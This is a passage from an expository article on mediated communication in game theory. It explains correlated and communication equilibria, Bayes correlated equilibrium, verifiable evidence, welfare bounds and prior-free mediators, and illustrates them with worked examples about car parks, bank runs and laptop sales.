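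Some players may also be silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that a fifth of type a senders cannot reach the mediator. Recommending z after silence is a mistake for them, but the receiver still obeys and gets 2.7 on average. If more than half of type a senders were out of reach, the probability that a recommendation of z came from a type b sender's silence would be below two-thirds, its value when half of the pigeons were lost. The receiver would then prefer to play y, so type b would get 2 and full disclosure would break down.

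### What the mediator knows when it gives advice

Relying on reports and knowing the types are only two of the possibilities. In 1993 Forges compared five ways to extend Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with private information, and later writers still use her classification. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, restates four of them as conditions on the probabilities of actions for each type profile. They differ in what the mediator knows and in what each player hears:

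| Concept | What the mediator's choice can depend on | What a player hears |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing about types | An action for every type she might have |
| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing about types | The action for her true type only |
| Communication equilibrium | Reported types | The action for the type she reported |
| Bayesian solution | True types | The action for her true type |

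In a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives each player something like a manual, with one page for each type she might have. The mediator can correlate different players' manuals but writes them without knowing anyone's type. Each player reads her whole manual, then follows the page for her real type.

The agent-normal-form version treats each type of a player as a separate person who sees only her own page. This is harder to arrange, because somebody has to keep her from reading the other pages. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) therefore treats this concept as requiring a mediator that knows everyone's type. Fujii knows of no realistic setting where it arises naturally.

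A device can also reflect the players' types without asking the players or checking what they report. Milchtaich gives the example of a trawler whose asking price depends on recent sea conditions, which also affect how much other boats have to sell. A signal that depends on the weather can then carry information about the players' types. He also makes much finer distinctions, such as whether the messages are random and whether they depend on the recipient's own type, and finds 14 or 15 classes of outcomes for correlated equilibria and between 15 and 17 for communication equilibria.

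Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium and an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. Both inclusions follow from what a player can do with her manual. If she lies to a mediator about her type, she gets the page for the type she reports instead of her own. With the whole manual she already has both pages, so if it gives her no profitable deviation, no lie can give her one either. Communication equilibria and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria both satisfy the obedience conditions, so they are all Bayesian solutions.

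Neither of the two middle concepts contains the other. A game from Milchtaich shows what a mediator can gain from reports. Two players each have type "plus" or "minus", with all four combinations equally likely, and each goes left or right. They should go the same way if both are plus and opposite ways otherwise. Suppose both get 1 when they do this and 0 when they don't.

A mediator that asks players for their types can toss a coin to pick one of the two suitable pairs of actions. Both players then always get 1, the most they can get, so neither has a reason to lie or disobey. No pair of manuals can do this. If both plus pages are "left", both minus pages have to be "right", since each minus has to avoid the other player's plus. But then two minus players both go right, when they need to go different ways. The same problem arises if both plus pages are "right". Every pair of manuals fails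 for at least one of the four combinations of types, so the players can expect at most 3/4 without reports.

The mediator in this game needs to know the players' types, even though a player learns nothing about the other's type from her recommendation. Whatever the types, each player hears "left" half of the time. Forges's 1993 paper gave an important place to this property, which she called conditional independence. Forges (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*, re-examined the definitions because of a mistake in the earlier paper. Fujii points out that any rule that manuals can carry out has the property, but that no set of manuals can carry out some of the rules that have it. Manuals can carry out a rule exactly when the players could produce the same outcomes by watching a public lottery and then acting independently, each according to her own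 type.

Another of Fujii's examples shows how a manual can reveal too much. Player 2 picks a number from 1 to 4 and wants player 1 to avoid it. Player 1 has three equally likely types, and one of them is a guesser, who can take a safe payoff of ½ or try to match player 2's number and get 1 if she succeeds. The mediator picks the number at random and advises player 1 as follows:

| Player 2's number | Guesser | Second type | Third type |
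|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe action | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Safe action | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Safe action | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Safe action | 1 | 3 |

The other two types of player 1 get ½ by following this advice and can't get more. The guesser could pretend to be the second type and learn whether the number is low or high, or pretend to be the third and learn whether it is odd or even. Either lie leaves two possible numbers, so she would guess correctly half the time and get ½ on average, no more than the safe action gives her. The rule is therefore a communication equilibrium. With the whole manual, however, she could read both of the other pages and work out the number. She would then get 1 every time, and player 1's average over all three types would rise from ½ to 2/3.

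A small change to this game separates agent-normal-form correlated equilibria from communication equilibria in the other direction. Let a correct guess pay 1.2 instead of 1. A guesser who sees only her own page would get 0.3 by guessing blindly, so she still takes the safe action. But if she can lie to the mediator, one false report gives her an expected payoff of 0.6, and the rule is no longer a communication equilibrium. Here is where each example belongs:

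| Rule | Strategic form | Agent normal form | Communication equilibrium | Bayesian solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same way or opposite ways | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number game, correct guess pays 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number game, correct guess pays 1.2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full disclosure to the receiver | No | No | No | Yes |

Full disclosure fails the first two tests because the receiver's manual would have to depend on the sender's type, and it fails the third because type b would lie. Fujii shows that all four concepts reduce to Bayes-Nash equilibrium when each player acts only on her own type and her own private randomization, so that the players' actions are correlated only through their types.

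### A mediator that knows more than the players

All four concepts limit the mediator to what the players know between them. A regulator who has run a stress test on a bank may know something about it that no depositor knows. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extend the Bayesian solution to this case. Let *ω* be a fact that affects payoffs, such as whether the bank is solvent. A rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if

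Σ *π*(*s*, *ω* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t*, *s*, *ω*) [*u*(*a*, *c*; *t*, *s*, *ω*) − *u*(*b*, *c*; *t*, *s*, *ω*)] ≥ 0

for every player, type *t*, recommendation *a* and alternative *b*, where the sums now also run over *ω*. This is still only an obedience condition. If the players' types together determine *ω*, the mediator has no extra knowledge and the concept reduces to the Bayesian solution.

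The mediator doesn't have to learn *ω*, as long as its advice can depend on *ω*. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) compare the mediator to a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition. The choice of test determines how much the result will reveal.

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) uses the example of a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who withdraws her money ("runs") gets 0. If she stays, she loses 1 when the bank is insolvent and gains less than 1, say 0.9, when it is solvent. With no other information, she expects to lose 0.05 by staying, so she always runs. A mediator that knew only what she knows could not change this.

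A regulator whose advice can depend on the bank's condition can do much better. It always advises her to stay if the bank is solvent, and advises her to run one time in ten if the bank is insolvent. When she hears "stay", her possible gain and loss balance exactly, so she is willing to obey. She now runs only 5% of the time.

Now suppose that she also has a tip of her own about the bank, which is right 70% of the time. The regulator can do less, because she needs more convincing after a bad tip. How much it can do depends on whether it knows what she has heard:

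| | Runs on a solvent bank | Runs on an insolvent bank |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 30% | 70% |
| Regulator that has to ask about the tip | 0% | 61% |
| Regulator that knows the tip | 0% | 43% |

A regulator that knows the tip always advises a depositor with a good tip to stay. It also advises a depositor with a bad tip to stay if the bank is solvent, but warns her 61% of the time if it isn't. A depositor gets a bad tip 70% of the time when the bank is insolvent, so the regulator warns her 43% of the time overall in that case.

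If the regulator had to ask depositors for their tips, this rule would fail. A depositor with a good tip expects 0.33 if she admits it, because the regulator then never warns her. If she claimed a bad tip, she would get the warnings as well and expect about 0.51. The honesty conditions therefore rule out the regulator's best plan, even though depositors would obey it. Bergemann and Morris show that in this example, the regulator does no better by asking for the tip than by giving every depositor the same information. Its best rule is then to warn everyone 61% of the time when the bank is insolvent.

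They also match these situations to Forges's terms. A regulator that knows the tip corresponds to the Bayesian solution, one that asks about it to communication equilibrium, and one that can do neither to strategic-form correlated equilibrium. The match is exact when the regulator knows nothing beyond what the players know. They also show that, in general, giving players more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, because it gives them more ways to disobey. The designer gains no new options in return, since it could already have given them that information itself.

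Bayes correlated equilibrium is also useful when there is no mediator. Bergemann and Morris prove that it describes every outcome that could arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if the players had at least the information in the model. An economist who doesn't know exactly what firms have learned about demand can use it to find the range of possible behaviour, with the mediator serving only as a device for the calculation.

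### When players can prove only some things

In practice, a mediator can rarely check everything. A job applicant, for example, can show a degree certificate but can't prove that she works hard. *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* (Forges and Koessler, 2003) models this by letting the reports available to a player depend on the true state of the world. If every report is always available, nobody can prove anything, and the result is ordinary communication equilibrium.

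The value of a certificate depends on which lie it prevents. Suppose that in the sender-receiver game type a has a certificate that shows her type, while type b has none. The mediator can recommend x when it sees the certificate and z when it doesn't. Type a shows it because she gets 2 by doing so and −1 by hiding it, and type b can't imitate her. The receiver gets 3, as he would if the mediator could verify both types.

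If type b has the certificate instead, she can still withhold it and claim to be type a. The receiver's limit of 2.5 depended only on her being able to tell this lie, so the limit still holds and the certificate does not help the mediator.

Partial proof also causes trouble for the revelation principle. Strausz explains this with an example that Green and Laffont published in 1986. To put it in terms of loans, a lender faces a borrower of one of three types, who can show one certificate:

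| Borrower | Certificates she can show | Payoff from a small loan | Payoff from a large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 or 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Type 2 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Type 3 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

Every borrower wants the large loan, but the lender wants to give type 1 the small one. He can do this by offering the large loan only to borrowers who show certificate 3. Types 2 and 3 then show it, and type 1, who cannot, gets the small loan.

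Suppose showing certificate 1 counts as reporting "type 1", and so on. Under the lender's rule, type 2 reports that she is type 3. To get every type to report truthfully, he would have to give the large loan for certificate 2, but then type 1 would show certificate 2 too. So a rule that relies on a false report achieves something that no truthful rule of this form can.

The usual proof fails here because it assumes that a player can send whatever the type she imitates would have sent. Type 2 got her large loan by showing certificate 3, which type 1 does not have. The proof works under what Green and Laffont called the nested range condition, which requires that a type who can pass for another can also show everything the other can show. This example violates the condition because type 1 can pass for type 2 by showing certificate 2 but can't show certificate 3.

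Strausz restores the principle by separating claims from evidence. The borrower first claims a type, and she can claim any of them. The lender then asks for certificate 1 if she claims to be type 1, and for certificate 3 if she claims to be type 2 or type 3. Each type can now report honestly and get the intended loan. Type 1 cannot get the large loan by claiming to be type 2, because she would have to show certificate 3.

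A mediator can likewise require proof of what players report. Let *E*(*t*) be the set of proofs that type *t* can produce, and let *e*(*t′*) be the proof that the mediator requires from anyone who claims to be type *t′*. The honesty and double-deviation conditions of communication equilibrium then have to hold only for false claims *t′* where *e*(*t′*) is in *E*(*t*). All of these conditions remain if every type can produce every proof. If each type has a proof that no other type can produce, only the obedience conditions are left, and the result is a Bayesian solution.

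A player may also make a claim and then fail to produce the evidence for it. As with silence, the mediator can deter this by threatening an outcome that is bad enough for every type, if one exists. Strausz shows that, when it does, a designer who can only react to the evidence players choose to show can achieve as much as one who can demand particular evidence. Without such an outcome, the designer may achieve less, because a player can gain by showing the wrong evidence or none at all.

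## How much is lost when a mediator must rely on honest reports?

In the sender-receiver game, a mediator that could check the sender's type raised the receiver's best payoff from 2.5 to 3 and left the sender's unchanged. Fujii works out how large such differences can become in a class of games where players divide tasks or resources.

The benchmark is the expected social welfare that a planner could achieve by learning everyone's type and choosing everyone's action. The price of stability is the best equilibrium's welfare divided by this optimum, and the price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's welfare divided by the same optimum. Despite the word "price", higher is better for both, and a ratio of 1 means no loss. The price of stability is relevant when a designer can choose the equilibrium, and the price of anarchy when play might settle on a bad one.

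Welfare in these games has diminishing returns, so an extra volunteer adds no more to a large team than to a small one. Extra work never reduces welfare, and the players' payoffs add up to no more than total welfare. Each player gets at least what her own action adds to welfare, given what the others do. In what Fujii calls basic games, she gets exactly that amount.

### A fifth of the welfare

One of Fujii's examples, retold here with volunteers, shows what a mediator can lose by having to ask. Vera can do only one job on any given day. It is either the cooking or a small errand, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Will can take the kitchen shift, which covers both the cooking and the errand, or he can answer the phones. The cooking is worth 2, the phones 1 and the errand 0.1, and a job that both of them do counts only once. Each gets a payoff equal to what his or her work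 adds:

| | Will takes the kitchen shift | Will answers the phones |
|---|---|---|
| **Vera can run the errand** | Vera 0, Will 2 (welfare 2.1) | Vera 0.1, Will 1 (welfare 1.1) |
| **Vera can cook** | Vera 0, Will 0.1 (welfare 2.1) | Vera 2, Will 1 (welfare 3) |

A mediator that can check whether Vera can cook sends Will to the phones when she can and to the kitchen when she can't. Obeying is in Will's interest, and welfare averages 2.55, the optimum. Vera can't gain by staying silent if the mediator then sends Will to the kitchen, because she would get 0.

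A weak mediator cannot do as well, because it has to rely on Vera's report. Whatever her abilities, Vera is better off with Will on the phones, so she will make whichever report is more likely to send him there. She has no reason to lie only if the mediator sends him to the phones equally often after either report. Will then learns nothing about Vera from the advice, and he prefers the kitchen, where he adds 1.05 on average instead of 1. In the only communication equilibrium he always works in the kitchen, and welfare is 2.1, or 82% of the optimum.

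If the errand is worth *ε* instead of 0.1, the ratio is (4 + 2*ε*)/(5 + *ε*), which approaches 4/5 as *ε* shrinks, so even an arbitrarily small temptation to lie can cause a loss of nearly a fifth. If the errand is worth exactly nothing, Vera has no reason to lie on errand days, and an honest equilibrium reaches the optimum.

Verification removes the loss in every basic game. In these games, a player's payoff equals what she adds to welfare, so any change of action that raised her payoff would raise welfare by the same amount. No such change exists at the planner's optimum, so the mediator can recommend the optimal actions for each type profile and everyone will obey. In games where players can get more than they add, even the best Bayesian solution may reach only half of the optimal welfare.

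Without any mediator, the best equilibrium of a basic game with independent types always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the optimum, about 63%, and in some games it reaches no more than that. For example, suppose a large group of volunteers faces an equal number of tasks, and each volunteer can do only a small random selection of them. A planner who sees everyone's abilities can almost always give each volunteer a different task. If the volunteers have to choose without knowing what the others can do, they leave about 37% of the tasks undone, even if they agree on their strategies beforehand.

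### Verification can also make things worse

A mediator that knows everyone's type can also do more harm. In another of Fujii's games, there are as many tasks as volunteers. Half of the volunteers are beginners, who can each do only one task, picked at random, and the other half are experts, who can do any task. Experts share the credit for a task equally, and a beginner gets credit only if no expert works on the same task. In a large group, the beginners cover about 39% of the tasks, and a good planner would send the experts to another 50%.

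A bad mediator pairs each expert with a beginner and sends the expert to the beginner's task. Only 39% of the tasks get done, about 44% of what the planner could achieve. The experts still obey because at any other task they would, on average, share the credit with just as many other experts. The beginners get nothing, but they have no other task to switch to.

This bad outcome requires a mediator that knows the players' types without asking. If the mediator had to rely on reports, a beginner could name the wrong task, which would send her expert elsewhere and give her a chance of getting credit for her own task. She could also hide her task by staying silent.

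Fujii proves that with independent types, every communication equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimum. The proof considers a lie that is open to every player:

1. She reports a random type drawn from the prior and ignores the advice. She then imagines random types for the others and does what the planner would want from her, given her real type and their imagined ones.
2. Since her report is random, the others behave as they usually do in the equilibrium, whatever her real type is. Her payoff is at least what her part of an optimal plan would add to their usual work.
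3. Because of diminishing returns, these additions sum to at least the optimum minus the equilibrium's welfare.
4. The lie doesn't pay in equilibrium, so the players already get at least this much in total. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least the optimum minus itself, which means at least half of the optimum.

A player can't use this lie if the mediator knows her type, because the mediator can then direct the others to the tasks she can do. The possibility of lying protects the beginners here, although it reduces welfare by up to a fifth in Vera's game.

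The table shows what share of the optimum players can count on in every game of the class when types are independent:

| | Best equilibrium (basic games) | Worst equilibrium (all games in the class) |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 63% | 50% |
| Weak mediator | Between 63% and 80% | 50% |
| Mediator that knows the types | 100% | Between 32% and 44% |

The exact figures for two of the cells are still unknown. If the types of the *n* players are correlated, the best equilibrium without a mediator can fall to a fraction of the optimum on the order of 1/√*n*, while the best Bayesian solution of a basic game still reaches the optimum.

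### Paying for honesty with information

Vera had no decision to make, so information was worthless to her, and her mediator had nothing to offer her for admitting that she couldn't cook. A player who also chooses an action can use information about the others, so a mediator can reward her with more of it when she makes a report that otherwise hurts her. Dai and Merotto work out when this reward is enough to make communication possible.

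As an invented example of their model, suppose two car parks compete in the same city. Each operator knows whether there is an event near her own car park that day, but not whether there is one near her rival's. Each car park has an event nearby on half of all days, independently of the other. If an operator charges *p* and her rival charges *r*, she sells *b* − *p*/2 + *r*/4 spaces, where *b* is 57 on event days and 3 on quiet days. She has no costs. Her best price is *b* plus a quarter of the price she expects from her rival, and her expected revenue is then half the square of her price.

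Without a mediator, each operator charges $13 on quiet days and $67 on event days. Now suppose that both use an app that asks for their demand and recommends these prices:

| Her report | Rival reports "quiet" | Rival reports "event" |
|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | $4 | $20 |
| "Event" | $68 | $68 |

An operator who reports a quiet day can tell from her recommendation what her rival reported, while one who reports an event cannot. Each recommended price is the operator's best choice given what she knows. For instance, an operator told to charge $20 knows that her rival will charge $68, so her best price is 3 + 17 = 20. An operator told to charge $68 knows that her rival is equally likely to charge $20 or $68, an average of $44, so her best price is 57 + 11 = 68.

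Honesty pays too, even for an operator who plans to ignore the recommended price after lying:

| | Reports "quiet" | Reports "event" | No app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue on a quiet day | $104 | $98 | $84.50 |
| Revenue on an event day | $2,210 | $2,312 | $2,244.50 |

Reporting an event makes the rival charge $44 on average instead of $36. This is worth $26 on a quiet day but $134 on an event day, when there are more customers to gain. Reporting a quiet day gives the operator information about the rival's price, and that information is worth $32 on either kind of day. The operator therefore prefers the information on a quiet day and the higher rival price on an event day.

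If the app told both operators everything, it could not reward a report of "quiet", and both would always report an event. The same problem arises if the operators announce their demand publicly, because each hears the other's announcement whatever she says. Dai and Merotto prove that when firms have private information about demand and never price below cost, such public talk cannot affect prices.

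### When information is not enough

In Dai and Merotto's general model, a player of type *t* chooses a number *a*. If the others' numbers add up to *A*, her payoff is

(*α* + *φt* + *ρA* − *a*/2)*a* + (*β* + *ψt*)*A*,

plus a term that depends only on her type. Her best action is *α* + *φt* plus *ρ* times the total she expects from the others. Since *ρ* is positive, she wants to do more when they do more, which economists call strategic complements. Types are independent, and *ρ* is small enough for the game without a mediator to have only one equilibrium.

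The payoff from any report then splits into two parts, as it did for the car parks. The first is what the player would get by responding to the others' average behaviour after her report. The second is the value of the information in her recommendation, which equals half the variance of the actions the mediator recommends after that report. This part depends on her report but not on her true type.

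Preferences have aligned differences if the types that prefer to take higher actions gain at least as much as other types when other players take higher actions. In symbols, the condition is *φ*(*ρφ* + *ψ*) ≥ 0. If this expression is negative, preferences have misaligned differences, and by Dai and Merotto's first theorem a weak mediator cannot change the outcome, however the types are distributed.

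Suppose that higher types prefer higher actions. Players follow recommendations only if those who report higher types can, on the whole, expect higher actions from the others. But players report honestly only if the mediator gives those higher actions to the players who value them most, and under misaligned differences these are the lower types. Information cannot resolve the conflict, because it is worth the same to every type. Both requirements can hold only if a player's report doesn't affect what she can expect from the others, in which case the advice is useless to everyone. This would be true even if the mediator could pay players according to their reports.

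With aligned differences, a mediator can change the outcome if and only if one of the extreme types is far enough from the average. Write *m* for the average type and *v* for what a player of that type would gain, without a mediator, from a one-unit rise in the others' total. With *n* players, the condition is

|*m* − *t*\*| > |*v*| / ( *ρ*|*φ*| / (2(1 − *ρ*(*n* − 1))) + |*ρφ* + *ψ*| ),

where *t*\* is the lowest type if *φ* and *v* have the same sign and the highest type if they have opposite signs. This is the type that is easiest to persuade to accept worse behaviour from the others in return for information. If even this type refuses, so will all the rest.

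For the car parks, *ρ* is 1/4, *φ* is 1 and *ψ* is 0. The average price without the app is $40, and each extra dollar on the rival's price brings a quarter of a customer, so *v* is 10. The right side is 10/(1/6 + 1/4) = 24. The theorem assumes a continuous range of types, so suppose *b* can be anything from 3 to 57, with an average of 30. The lowest demand is 27 below the average, which is more than 24, so some app can help. If the city grew and every level of demand rose by 5, the lowest would still be 27 below the average, but the threshold would rise to 28. No app could then get useful reports from the operators. Higher costs have the opposite effect, because they reduce what a firm gains when its rivals charge more.

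### Competing on price with secret costs

If firms have private information about costs instead of demand, a weak mediator can never affect their prices. In the model, a firm whose costs rise by a dollar raises its price by only 50 cents if its rivals' prices stay the same. A high-cost firm therefore charges more than a low-cost firm but makes less on each customer. The differences between them are misaligned because the firm that charges more gains less from the customers who switch to it when its rivals raise their prices.

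This may not be much of a loss to the firms. Dai and Merotto compare a weak mediator with one that knows the types, and judge both by the firms' total expected profit. The weak mediator always does strictly worse, unless the firms would do best with no information at all. With purely private costs, they would. The loss appears when a firm's secret affects both demand and costs, as the quality of its product might. If quality *t* adds *wt* to demand and (1 − *w*)*t* to unit costs, two firms with the same sensitivity to each other's prices as the car parks fall into three ranges:

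| Weight on demand, *w* | Weak mediator | Mediator that knows the types |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/11 | Changes nothing | Cannot raise total profit |
| Between 1/11 and 1/3 | Changes nothing | Raises total profit |
| 1/3 or more | Raises total profit if the extreme type is far enough from the average | Raises total profit by more |

The car parks are in the last range, since their secrets concern only demand. An app that could verify demand would do best by telling both operators everything, and each would make $1,240.64 a day on average. Each makes $1,164.50 without an app and $1,208 with the app described above, which captures 57% of the possible gain. Dai and Merotto show that firms could reach the same maximum without verified reports if they gave the mediator access to their data before seeing it themselves.

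Every type gains whenever a weak mediator changes the outcome in these games, unlike type b in the sender-receiver game. An operator could always report a type at random, and her rival would then charge the same on average as without the app. Anything she learned about the rival's price could only help her. She reports honestly only if doing so is at least as good for her as reporting at random.

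A gain in "welfare" here means only that firms make more money, because customers do not count as players. In this model, firms gain by adjusting their prices to each other's demand, not by charging more on average. The average price is $40 without the app and stays there under any advice that firms are willing to follow. The model leaves out other ways pricing software might help firms collude, such as setting prices for them or punishing those that undercut the others.

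### What a seller would pay for verification

Corrao and Dai study senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are. They compare a sender's best equilibrium payoff under direct talk with her best under verified information, and split the difference into two parts. The value of mediation is what she gains when a weak mediator replaces direct talk. The value of verifiability is what she further gains when the mediator can check the facts, a case economists call Bayesian persuasion.

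The laptop that suits designers with probability 1/5 and gamers otherwise is a case in point. Say that it costs $300 and is worth $900 to a buyer whom it suits and nothing to anyone else. A platform that relies on the seller's reports raises average sales from 2 to 2⅓. A platform that can check the facts no longer needs the label "for designers", which was there only to keep the seller honest. It can use "for either" whenever the laptop suits designers and half of the time when it suits gamers. Designers are then just willing to buy, and sales average 2.6:

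| | Seller's average revenue | Buyers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | $600 | $840 |
| Platform that relies on reports | $700 | $920 |
| Platform that checks the facts for the seller | $780 | $840 |

The seller's extra $80 from verification comes entirely from the buyers. With either platform, a buyer stays away only if she knows that the laptop doesn't suit her, so the total gain from trade is the same. The weak platform leaves some of that gain to buyers because it sometimes has to tell them the truth when doing so hurts the seller.

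Corrao and Dai prove that, in games of this kind, whenever verified information would give the sender more than direct talk, it would also give her more than any weak mediator. They take the weak mediator's rule and make the messages that are good for the sender slightly more frequent and the bad ones slightly less. The receiver's average belief still equals the prior, as it must with any honest source of information, because honest reporting already requires the sender's payoff to be uncorrelated with the receiver's belief. A mediator that can check the facts can therefore use the new rule, which gives the sender more unless every message already gave her the same payoff. In that case, direct talk would have done just as well.

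For the laptop, the weak platform uses the labels "for gamers", "for either" and "for designers" with overall frequencies of 8/15, 6/15 and 1/15. If we shift these frequencies in proportion to how far each label's sales are above or below average, until "for designers" reaches zero, we get 6/15, 9/15 and 0, which is the best rule with verification.

How the gap divides depends on what buyers believe at the start. These are the average sales for different prior probabilities that the laptop suits designers:

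| Probability that it suits designers | Direct talk | Weak mediator | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2 | 2⅓ | 2.6 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

At 1/2, everyone buys anyway. At 4/5, only the designer buys at the start. The platform would like to make buyers less sure that the laptop suits designers, but it has no bad news to balance this with. Making them even more sure would not lose the seller the sale to the designer.

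If the receiver has finitely many actions, simple tests determine, for almost every prior, whether verification and mediation have value. Verification has value unless the prior is an average of beliefs that give the sender her highest payoff. Mediation has value exactly when a favourable belief lies between the prior and an unfavourable one, as with the laptop at 1/5.

Corrao and Dai apply these tests to a lobbyist who knows which of several policies would work. The policymaker can also keep the status quo, which the lobbyist likes least. Suppose there are three policies, and a mistake harms the policymaker three times as much as a success benefits her, so she adopts a policy only if she is at least 75% sure of it. An intermediary then helps the lobbyist if the policy he likes least of the three has more than a 25% chance of being the right one. If the chance is lower, and the policymaker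 is not already sure enough to adopt his favourite, only verification helps. More harmful mistakes make the policymaker more cautious and widen the range of priors at which an intermediary is useful.

These results depend on the sender wanting the same thing whatever the facts are. In the carrier pigeon game, what she wants changes with the facts, and mediation by the unreliable pigeon already gives her as much as a mediator that knew her type could.

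*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) considers an expert who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants a higher decision than the decision maker does. It gives exact figures for this case, using a 2009 result by Goltsman and co-authors on the best mediator. If the expert wants the decision to be 1/4 higher, direct talk conveys nothing, and the decision maker's mean squared error is 1/12. The best mediator without verification reduces the error to 1/16. Verification would reduce it to zero, so this mediator achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement. If the expert wants the decision to be 1/8 higher, direct talk does as well as the best mediator without verification, and both leave an error of 7/192 that only verification could remove.

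## Can a mediator work without knowing how likely each type is?

The mediator's best rule often depends on the common prior, and it can fail if the prior is even slightly wrong. In the sender-receiver game, the receiver's best rule with a weak mediator recommends y a third of the time after "a" and two-thirds of the time after "b". This works because the two types are equally likely. Suppose type b's probability is 51%, and the receiver knows this but the mediator doesn't. When the receiver hears y, he faces type b with probability 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds, so he plays z. Type b then gets 0 by being honest and 2/3 by claiming to be type a, so she lies. Recommending y one percentage point more often after each report would keep the rule working only if type b's probability is at most 50.4%.

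The prior can also determine whether a mediator can help at all. In the car park example, where demand *b* ranges from 3 to 57, Dai and Merotto's condition implies that some app can help the operators if average demand is above 15, but none can otherwise. A developer who doesn't know the average can't tell whether a useful app exists. Checking the operators' reports would not remove the dependence on the prior, because a player's beliefs about the others also affect whether she obeys.

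### Why a common prior is a lot to assume

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, give two reasons not to assume a known distribution of types. A real designer is unlikely to know the distribution, and even if she does, the participants may not know it or agree with it. Both problems are worse when there are many players. Cummings and colleagues use the example of people choosing stocks for their retirement accounts. Prices depend on the decisions of millions of investors, and it is implausible that they all know the distribution from which everyone's preferences are drawn. Rogers and Roth point out that in some large games, players may not even know that the others exist.

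The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would approximate reality only by assuming less and less common knowledge. He objected, for example, to the assumption that everyone knows what one player believes about another's preferences. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes robust mechanism design as a response to this critique. Morris also raises a philosophical objection in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asking why economists let each person have her own utility function but not her own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

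A mediator can't use the textbook method of getting the prior from the players, because a mediator can't punish anyone. As *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) describes the method, the designer asks everyone to report the prior, punishes them all if their reports disagree, and otherwise runs the best mechanism for the prior they reported. The paper calls this rather unrealistic. The designer can instead learn from experience, but only if the same situation comes up many times. Camara and colleagues show how a drug company that repeatedly seeks a regulator's approval could do this, provided that the regulator also learns well.

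### Advice that works for every combination of types

Kearns and colleagues set out to design mediators that use no prior at all. They have two goals:

- Using the mediator truthfully and following its advice should be an approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium.
- The resulting play should be an approximate equilibrium of the complete-information game defined by the players' true types.

In their model, a player's payoff depends on her own type and on everyone's actions, but not on the others' types. As before, *t* is her type, *s* is the list of the others' types, and the mediator recommends *a* to her and *c* to the others. Write E[… | *t*, *s*] for an average over the mediator's recommendations after reports *t* and *s*. Being truthful and obedient is an *η*-approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium if, for every player,

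E[*u*(*a*, *c*; *t*) | *t*, *s*] ≥ E[*u*(*f*(*a*), *c*; *t*) | *t′*, *s*] − *η*

for all types *t* and *s*, every report *t′* and every plan *f*. The report can also be ⊥, which stands for opting out, and *f* is then a single fixed action. With a strong mediator, ⊥ is the only alternative to the truth.

The condition for a communication equilibrium is similar, but it averages over *s* using the player's beliefs *π*. Here the inequality doesn't depend on beliefs and must hold for each *s* separately, so a player who learned everyone else's type would still gain at most *η* by deviating. The inequality therefore also holds on average, which makes honesty and obedience an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium under every prior, even if the players disagree about the prior. The condition assumes that the others are truthful and obedient. If they weren't, the player might have good reason to deviate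 too.

Bergemann and Morris show in *Robust mechanism design* that the strong condition of ex-post incentives is necessary if a planner wants to achieve one particular outcome for each type profile, whatever the players believe about each other.

The second goal makes it easier to get players to obey. The app that sends Ana to her back road on Ben's airport days and to the highway on his town days always recommends part of an equilibrium of the complete-information game. Its advice is therefore best for Ana on each day separately, and she will follow it however often she thinks Ben goes to the airport. The coin toss that kept Ben honest doesn't have this property, because Ana would ignore the advice to take the highway if he went to the airport more than two days in three.

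Equilibria of the complete-information game can also be much more efficient than Bayes-Nash equilibria. Rogers and Roth consider traffic games in which delays rise linearly with the number of cars. The total delay in a complete-information equilibrium of these games is never more than 2.5 times the minimum, but Tim Roughgarden observed that Bayes-Nash equilibria have no such limit if drivers' types can be correlated.

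Honesty is still a problem. Ben lied because his report determined where the only other driver went. In a city with thousands of drivers, one report should matter much less. Kearns and colleagues therefore study large games, and call a game *λ*-large if one player's change of action never changes another player's payoff by more than *λ*. A player's action can still affect her own payoff by any amount.

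Their mediators compare with those of Myerson and Forges as follows:

| | Communication equilibrium | Prior-free mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Known to everyone | Not needed |
| Games | Any finite game | Large games |
| Honesty and obedience | Exactly optimal, on average over the others' types | Approximately optimal, for every type profile |
| Outcome | Anything that satisfies the incentive conditions | An approximate equilibrium of the complete-information game |

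### When one report changes everyone's advice

The obvious design is for the mediator to collect the players' reports, compute an equilibrium of the game with the reported types, and recommend that each player take their action in that equilibrium. If everyone has reported honestly, nobody gains by disobeying. But a player may still gain by lying or opting out, even in a very large game.

Suppose each of *n* players chooses A or B, and each has a favourite among the two, which is her type. Her payoff is the share of the other players who match her action, plus 0.2 times the share of the others who play her favourite. If everyone plays the same action, the payoffs are:

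| | Everyone plays A | Everyone plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A-fan** | 1.2 | 1 |
| **B-fan** | 1 | 1.2 |

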